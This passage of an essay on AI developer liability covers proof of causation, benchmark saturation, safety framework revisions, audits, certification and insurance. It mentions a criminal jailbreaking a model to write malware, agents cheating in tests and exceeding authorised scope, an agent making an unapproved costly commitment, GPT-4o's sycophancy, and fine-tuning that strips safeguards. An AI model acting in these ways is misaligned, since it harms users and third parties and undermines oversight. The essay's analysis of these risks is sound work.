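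- if so, a 90 per cent chance that the criminal would have given up, instead of finding another jailbreak or using another company's model

Each estimate is well above half, but their product is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50.4 per cent. If the first estimate were 65 per cent, the product would be about 47 per cent and the owner should lose.

Weak tests hurt the owner most here. Nobody knows how often red teams miss flaws, so the 70 per cent figure is largely a guess. The owner's expert found a flaw in 30 hours, but only after reading the criminal's chat logs. If the developer hires two teams that haven't seen the logs and neither finds a flaw, 70 per cent will look too high.

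Courts can accept weaker proof of causation than this arithmetic would require. Ramakrishnan describes a 1962 case in which a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing sailor, who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed his absence. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, yet the appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Judges tend to be most lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. An email showing that managers skipped the red-teaming to beat a rival to market would therefore help the owner a great deal, and without one the owner would find it hard to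 count on leniency.

In the developer's own tests, the model solved 6 per cent of the 200 hacking tasks. The owner's expert repeats the tasks with ordinary software tools and 50 attempts at each, and the model solves 45 per cent, so the developer's testing starts to look careless. The developer might have won the case if it had compared novices working with and without the model and found that both groups wrote equally good malware. It could then have argued that the criminal didn't need the model. It never made that comparison, so its evaluation doesn't help it dispute causation. On these facts, the owner's case would probably reach a jury, which could decide for either side.

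### When the model itself behaves like a wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan proposes an easier route for some victims. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the malfunction alone would be enough evidence of breach for the case to go to a jury, which could find for the victim without any evidence about the developer's tests. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Victims would still have to prove causation and damage.

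A malfunction might be conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, such as fraud, or conduct that violates people's clear expectations of safety, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. Negligence law already allows a similar inference about accidents that ordinarily result from carelessness, and the new European directive presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. Ramakrishnan argues that AI victims particularly need such a rule because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access, and few may be willing to testify against them.

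The warehouse owner would gain little, because the model was following a criminal's instructions. But if an agent doing routine work for an honest customer had broken into the refrigeration controls without being told to, proof of the break-in would be enough to establish breach. A 2025 California law, AB 316, would prevent the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence.

One objection is that victims who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to uncover it. Lawsuits over cars have exposed dangerous designs and led to recalls. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make people with good claims bear the burden of informing the public, and that the prospect of punitive damages still gives victims a reason to investigate.

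I would expect developers to press a different point, that a malfunction may be poor evidence of carelessness.

 

Suppose careful developers' agents commit a serious wrong once in 10 million tasks and careless developers' agents once in 100,000. The careless developers' agents are then 100 times as dangerous, and it is sound to infer carelessness from a malfunction. If the careful rate were once in 200,000, the careless developers' agents would be only twice as dangerous, and many malfunctions would come from developers who had done nothing wrong. Nobody has measured these rates in real use. Cheating rates varied widely between agents in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that developers' choices can make a very large difference. That favours the proposal, but even the best agents in those tests sometimes cheated.

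### Judging design features instead of test scores

Another proposal would spare courts most of the argument over test scores. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which a developer takes reasonable care if its agent has four features:

- it describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval before taking it
- it shows its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice
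- it checks during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted
- it keeps records that nobody can secretly alter

Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A court applying the standard would ask whether the agent had to get approval before making such a large commitment, which an engineer can establish from the code, the logs and the user interface. The court wouldn't need to know how often the agent overspent in tests. It could hold missing or incomplete logs against the developer.

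But a feature can exist without working. Yao acknowledges that users may approve everything out of habit, and that the standard still needs experimental testing. If 95 of every 100 users click "yes" without reading, the approval step prevents very little, but a court would learn this only from the kind of test evidence the standard was meant to avoid. The standard would also do little to help the warehouse owner, because the criminal would have approved every step.

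## How fast model change affects a fixed standard of care

The warehouse case might reach trial two or three years after the model's release. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, its 200 hacking tasks would be easy for newer models, and its safety framework might contain quite different commitments. The jury would still have to decide what reasonable care required on the day of release.

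### How quickly tests wear out

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that the model had also solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. On a saturated test, the best models score so close to the maximum that testers can no longer tell them apart.

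Tests that matter more for liability also become too easy for new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. No later model can score higher, so the benchmark can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one.

METR tries to avoid this problem with a measure that has no maximum score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first records how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

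The measure has no upper limit, but the tasks used to estimate it are limited in length. In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

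METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Just over three months later, in May, METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged set.

METR published its latest results on 20 November, using much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. If testers wrote tasks eight times as long as the best model can handle today, then in about 11 months the best model would solve half of them.

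Those doublings don't all represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature that wrote a time horizon into a statute as a danger threshold would need to know where difficulty barely rises with task length.

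Some abilities are also improving more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Tests that a computer can mark seem to stop being useful first, partly because developers can train models on similar tasks. Unfortunately, these tests are also the cheapest to repeat and the easiest to explain to a jury.

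Researchers can write harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematics problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and four other models solved none. But mathematics has a supply of famous unsolved problems and software that can check the answers, whereas a harder biology test may require another eight-week laboratory trial.

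When developers run out of hard tests, they have to rely more on opinion. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. An opposing expert can attack an opinion in court more easily than a test score.

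### When the tested model is not the one in use

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that before release the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. It thought the likely cause was a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

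A user harmed on 26 April would have been talking to a different model from the one that answered on 20 April, although both were called GPT-4o. The old model's good test results would be poor evidence that the new one was safe. The testers' doubts about the new model would be much better evidence of its safety or danger, and they would help the victim. But to bring any claim, the victim would need records showing which version produced the conversation.

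Besides changing a model's weights, developers rewrite the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, adjust its filters and connect it to new tools. The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software. Both results may be correct for their own set-ups. A test of dangerous abilities can similarly understate them if it uses basic software.

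Customers can also train a model further, or fine-tune it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a business could weaken them by accident. Under Europe's new product liability directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. But when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer may still be in control.

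It makes sense to treat the product as the whole set-up that the victim encountered: the weights, instructions, filters and tools on the day of the harm. Earlier test results, good or bad, still count if nothing that affects the tested behaviour has changed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of runs of a test informed by the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Someone harmed by GPT-6 Astra could not fairly rely on the GPT-5.6 Sol result.

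A developer can check whether an old result still applies by repeating part of the test. Suppose a chatbot mishandled 1 per cent of test conversations about suicide before an update, and the developer runs 300 new conversations afterwards. If the failure rate were still 1 per cent, the developer would expect about three failures, and would see 12 or more less than once in 10,000 times. If it finds 12, the old result therefore no longer applies. If it finds four, it can't tell whether the rate has changed, because an unchanged rate would produce at least four failures about a third of the time.

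Repeating evaluations takes little effort, but it detects only behaviour that they measure. OpenAI could have repeated all its standard evaluations of GPT-4o in April 2025 and still missed the model's flattery of users.

### Why written rules lag

Legislatures could write the required tests into law, but someone would then have to keep the law up to date. The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule's content is fixed before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A court settles much of a standard's content afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed.

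Rules cost more to write, because officials have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would call excessive, and every court has to decide. Kaplow therefore concluded that rules are better for conduct that occurs often in similar forms, since officials do the work once and everyone benefits. Standards are better for rare or varied conduct. In its simplest form, the condition for preferring a rule is

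F < n × s

where F is the extra cost of writing the rule, n is the number of decisions it will govern before it goes out of date, and s is the saving on each decision.

Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $20 million to write and saves $500,000 in expert and legal fees each time a developer releases a model. The rule must apply to more than 40 releases to be worthwhile. If the industry makes 48 major releases a year and the rule stays useful for two years, it applies to 96 releases and pays for itself. If it stays useful for only six months, it applies to 24 and costs more than it saves, so rapid change weakens the case for rules even when releases are frequent.

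By that reasoning, some parts of testing suit a standard and others suit rules. The choice of hacking benchmark and acceptable score suits a standard because the right choice may change within months. Duties to keep test records for six years, record which version produced each answer and report incidents within 15 days suit rules because they hardly go out of date. Rules also suit some common harms. Chatbots have a great many conversations about suicide, for example, and a requirement to direct those users to a crisis line would still make sense in five years.

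Standards normally become clearer as courts decide cases, because later defendants can see what earlier ones did wrong. With AI, this guidance may arrive too late. A verdict in 2029 about the testing of a 2026 model would clarify the law on tests that developers no longer use.

Detailed rules can take a long time to write, as the EU's AI Act shows. The act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work inside medical devices, but states many of them in general terms. Technical standards were supposed to supply the details, and a developer that followed them would be presumed to comply with the parts of the act they covered. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

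Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the omnibus, that would postpone them until the standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Stanciuc reports that the final package cut back the act and delayed a core part of it.

The postponement spares companies from complying with duties that nobody has explained in detail. But until the high-risk duties apply, an injured patient can't cite a breach of them to make a European court presume that a product was defective. Even if the standards had been finished on time, they would have reflected what experts knew in early 2025, before agents could complete a day's work.

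The duties for frontier models follow a separate timetable and have applied since August 2025. For these duties, the Commission relied on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in nine months. The experts could work that quickly partly because many of the code's requirements are open-ended.

### How one company's framework changed

Developers face the same choice when they write their own safety frameworks. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates. Anthropic's is the oldest and has one of the clearest public histories. Much of this comparison comes from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which goes back to the first version.

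| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Tests at least every three months | Tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
| Evidence | Tests chosen in advance | An argument that the model is far enough from a threshold | An argument about overall risk |
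| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Do not train or deploy, with an exception if rivals lack similar safeguards | No general promise to pause |

The second version moved from rules towards a standard. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The company had also exceeded its three-month testing interval by three days. It said that the extra time had produced better tests, and that frequent testing had taken up time staff could have spent improving their methods. It extended the interval to six months.

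The third version is more controversial. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

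Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new commitments for the research organisation GovAI. They were initially rather negative about the change, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

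Their argument is a persuasive defence of candour, but the change still matters in court. A victim could have cited the old promise as evidence that Anthropic thought a pause was reasonable, and the new text gives a victim much less to cite. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their promises too, and if they do, industry custom will also weaken. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes its reasons. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. It also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

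Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Version 3.3, which changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the release of Fable 5. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and the timing does not disprove this. A victim's lawyer would still want to know how the model would have been assessed under the earlier wording.

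The threshold for automated AI research has changed as well. Until 2026, a model reached the next level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 changed the test to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

After reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That week, the company had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up in capabilities as 1.3 to 3 times.

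The range is wide enough that both positions are defensible. The public can't determine which is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but a court could order the company to disclose it.

### Fixing the date of judgment

Courts are supposed to judge care by what a reasonable person would have known and done at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after operations in 1947 because disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody in 1947 knew that this could happen, so the hospital was not negligent. Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". By 1954 the risk was known, so a hospital that made the same mistake then could not have pleaded ignorance.

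Jurors find it hard to judge a decision only by what was known when it was made. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who considered the question beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Jurors could react similarly to an AI developer that skipped a test because the failure seemed unlikely.

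A state-of-the-art test helps by tying the judgment to a date. The court considers the methods that existed then and ignores later ones. OpenAI designed its test of whether agents exceed their authorised scope after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so a court judging a release in May 2026 should not treat that test as available. It could still ask whether a careful developer would have thought of something similar.

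The date for judging a developer's care is harder to determine when the developer keeps updating the model. In a negligence claim, as under Europe's development-risk defence, the relevant date may be any day on which the developer could still have changed the product. Developers therefore need dated records of what they knew throughout a model's life.

### Keeping the standard current

The most direct remedy is to require developers to keep up with the state of the art. Europe's code of practice takes this approach in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), where signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. They also recognise that evaluation is necessary throughout a model's life. These commitments are more demanding than American negligence law.

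The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but it may still influence courts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations worldwide. An American expert witness could cite it as evidence of what careful developers do.

Under such a duty, a developer can't know in January what the law will require in July. It also has to decide whether a new method is a real advance. Open wording is hard to interpret even when the technology isn't changing. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still examining how to interpret a single commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Disputes over which red-teaming method is the state of the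 art will be harder to resolve.

Requiring a new test after a measured change is far more predictable. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. A company can calculate this in advance and schedule its tests. The rule must count successive increases together, because two threefold increases make a ninefold one. Even then, it would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's personality without a large increase in computing power. A better trigger would combine compute with the repeated spot checks described above, and also cover new tools and weaker filters. Each addition would catch more dangerous changes but make it harder to know when a new test is required.

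Expiry dates are simpler still. A law could bar developers from relying on test results more than six months old. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared already set a schedule for evaluations. The rule would be clear, but the date would be somewhat arbitrary, because a model that nobody has altered does not become more capable on its own, though people may find better ways to use or attack it. A fixed deadline can also lead to hurried testing, as Anthropic found with its three-month rule. And outside evaluators would struggle to keep up if every result in the industry expired twice a year. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and in May 2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

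None of these remedies would have caught a failure that no test covered, so developers also have to monitor their models after release and correct them. OpenAI discovered the problem with GPT-4o largely because users complained, and it limited the harm by acting within days. In the United States, sellers often have to warn customers about dangers they discover after a sale, but courts seldom require them to recall or improve the product. Europe's product liability directive goes further, since a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

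In American federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a victim from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. This reduces the risk that a fix will be treated as an admission of fault, which developers might fear. The victim can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer denies that.

A duty to monitor and update is the least predictable of the four remedies, because it has no natural end. A developer may have to watch a three-year-old model that a few customers still use, and a fix for one failure may cause another. A legislature could make the duty more manageable by letting developers end it when they withdraw a hosted model, after giving customers reasonable notice. The duty is nearly useless once a company has published a model's weights, because the company can release a corrected version but can't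 make anyone install it, so most of the care has to come before release.

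## Auditors, safe harbours and insurers as setters of the standard

A jury in a case about an old model has to settle questions about testing on which experts disagree. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, sympathises with jurors who must decide whether a company chose its tests reasonably ten years earlier.

Specialists could do part of the jury's work beforehand. An auditor could check a developer's testing and report on it. A certifier could approve a developer, which would then receive legal protection. An insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them.

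### What an auditor can promise

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check on a developer's safety claims and practices, based on secure access to non-public information. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would gain business from such audits, including the certification company UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up.

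The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, and at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
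| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also some model internals, training and test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, including their weights, and any decision or process | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and data centres, at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

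The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

An audit gives a developer evidence of care that predates the accident, and perhaps an advantage with cautious customers, but it doesn't give immunity. The strength of that evidence in court depends on the audit's level. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors with three weeks of API access found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the warehouse case, such a report would show that the developer had asked an outsider to look. It would be weak evidence of what a persistent criminal could do with the model, because auditors at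 this level can miss the same abilities that the developer's own 200 tasks missed. AAL-2 auditors would also rerun some of the developer's evaluations and attack its safeguards at length, so they might well have found the jailbreak.

Under this approach, auditors compare a company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have a safety policy. A developer could therefore pass a compliance audit by following an undemanding policy. To address this, they argue that auditors should choose their own tests and pass marks, instead of confirming that the company ran the tests it had picked.

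Even a competent audit can mislead if readers apply it too widely. The auditors may examine the public chatbot while one large customer uses a version with weaker safeguards. The company may relax a filter the week after they leave. It may protect its product well but store the model's weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors study the whole company, and that each conclusion lapse when the conditions behind it change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

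### How far present reviews fall short

Hardly any outside reviews come close to this. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Each review covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without another review. Evaluators mostly tested models and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. They worked under confidential contracts, and some developers did not name them. The paper counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, so the best public examples are only at the bottom of the scale.

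Money is another weakness. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong. But the credits alone were worth about as much as the paper's estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, and few evaluators could pay that much without the company's help.

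The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard illustrate the risk of auditors depending on a few large clients for most of their income. Some professions treat a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that specialises in auditing frontier AI developers would struggle to stay below that limit, because there are only a handful of them. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

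On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duties have a separate schedule (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The auditors will check compliance with the act, which resembles the California and New York laws. A clean report will therefore show that a developer followed the required procedures, but a victim's lawyer will be entitled to argue that it shows nothing more.

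### Protecting testers and finding enough of them

Outside testers take legal risks. To test a safeguard, they have to ask for things that a company's terms of service forbid, so the company could suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. A developer may also sue an auditor if its share price falls after the auditor publishes a bad result. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that they will sensibly turn down the most dangerous systems, where outside checks are most useful.

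The paper recommends legal protection for people who test in good faith, under rules disclosed in advance. Testers would have to report flaws responsibly, refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. The protection would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and a court could later check whether a tester had met the conditions. Developers can act without a statute by promising in their own terms not to punish such testing. Software companies already do this for people who report security holes.

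This protection needs limits. If a law shielded the auditor from liability for a careless audit, and the developer because it had passed that audit, nobody would have to compensate the victims. Brundage and colleagues warn against this gap. A sensible law would protect an auditor from a developer's retaliation over an honest finding but leave it liable for approving a model it had barely examined.

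There are also too few qualified auditors. A full audit needs experts in AI evaluation, computer security and governance, and sometimes in biological weapons. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but allowing other team members to take part if they disclose theirs. It also suggests training academic researchers, who have many of the right skills and could use the income. Training them would take time, and a law that required more audits than the field could supply would encourage rushed ones.

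### Certification in return for protection

The best-known proposal for a safe harbour is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under the proposal, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that check whether developers have met "a heightened standard of care". Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model, while the rest would remain under the ordinary law.

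Ball would have the private bodies certify companies rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly. The bodies might assess resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, alignment research and what a company publishes about its evaluations. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball takes no position on which approach is best and wants to find out by trying them.

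The protection would not cover an agent that broke into another company's computers without being told to, as in the attack on Hugging Face. It also would not cover claims under consumer protection law, so the states could still sue OpenAI for deception. A court would sometimes have to decide what counts as misuse, for example when a 14-year-old ignores a chatbot's age limit and comes to harm.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. A later version offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In May 2025, a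 committee held the bill back.

SB 813 returned in 2026 in a different form. In the January version, which BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* summarises, a state commission would designate "independent verification organizations". According to a California Assembly analysis, these bodies could audit whether an AI system complies with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The final bill appears to have no safe harbour, since StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) and CIO Dive describe the two laws without mentioning any immunity or presumption for developers. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verifiers.

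Other states have been more cautious. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia passed a law in April 2026 requiring a commission to study verification bodies. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot. No state appears to have enacted the original proposal to grant immunity in exchange for certification, so there is no record yet of how it works.

### When the certificate is wrong

The main objection to a safe harbour is that weak tests would let careless companies in and then protect them from lawsuits by the people they harm. Even a few wrong approvals can lead to a large share of the harm. Suppose 80 of every 100 releases come from careful developers and 20 from careless ones, and a certifier approves 90 per cent of the careful releases and 40 per cent of the careless ones. It certifies 72 careful releases and 8 careless ones, so nine in ten certified releases are careful. But if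 criminals do ten times as much damage with a careless release as with a careful one, those 8 account for slightly more than half of all the damage done with certified models (80 units against 72).

Immunity also makes the least difference to careful developers, who should win a negligence case anyway. The victims who lose most are those with good claims against developers that should not have been certified. Supporters can fairly reply that juries make mistakes too, that even a successful defence may take years and cost millions, and that a heightened standard makes developers do more than negligence law demands. These are real benefits, but the public gets them only if the certifier can tell careful developers from careless ones.

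A rebuttable presumption is less risky, because the warehouse's owner could still show the jury that its expert had broken a certified developer's safeguards in 30 hours. But the presumption may give the developer little beyond a certificate that impresses the jury, because the owner already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case.

Supporters of certification also reply that certifiers can correct their mistakes faster than legislatures can. Certifiers can withdraw a certificate when a model changes or someone finds a flaw, and they can ask for better tests every year. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

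Withdrawing certification would help future victims more than past ones. Suppose a certifier approves a model in January, learns in June that its red-teaming missed an easy jailbreak, and withdraws its approval. Someone harmed by a criminal in March still has no claim unless the withdrawal is backdated. But if certifiers can backdate withdrawals freely, developers lose the certainty they joined for. A legislature could compromise by allowing backdating only when the developer hid something or already knew about the weakness.

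Raising the standard may be hard as well. A certifier that demands an extra $1 million of red-teaming may lose clients to one that doesn't, which is a drawback of the competition Ball wants. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards invite companies to shop for a favourable opinion, while rigid ones turn into box-ticking. They take no side on liability shields in general, but they think the case is strongest for deliberate misuse that a developer could not have prevented even by following best practice, and that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. A developer that could not have prevented the misuse would probably win in court anyway, so a shield narrow enough to be safe may not attract many developers.

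### How an insurer might influence safety

An insurer has a better reason than a certifier to care whether a test works, because it pays when the test is wrong. But insurance can also make developers less careful, since somebody else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough good to outweigh this problem. Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

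Insurers can inspect a developer's practices, require particular precautions, refuse to cover the developer, reject its claim if it broke the policy's terms, or make it pay the first part of any loss. They can also pay for safety research. Their best-known tool is price. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and better safeguards would halve that chance. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, a fair annual premium is $1 million without the safeguards and $500,000 with them. If the safeguards cost $200,000 a year, the developer saves $300,000 a year by buying them.

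The insurer needs to know whether each developer's safeguards work. If tests are too weak to show this, and half of its customers have good safeguards, it has to charge everyone $750,000. Careful developers then overpay by $250,000, which subsidises careless ones by the same amount. Some careful developers may leave, which raises the price for the rest.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks insurers needed to reduce risk rather than just price it. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would at least give insurers some claims history.

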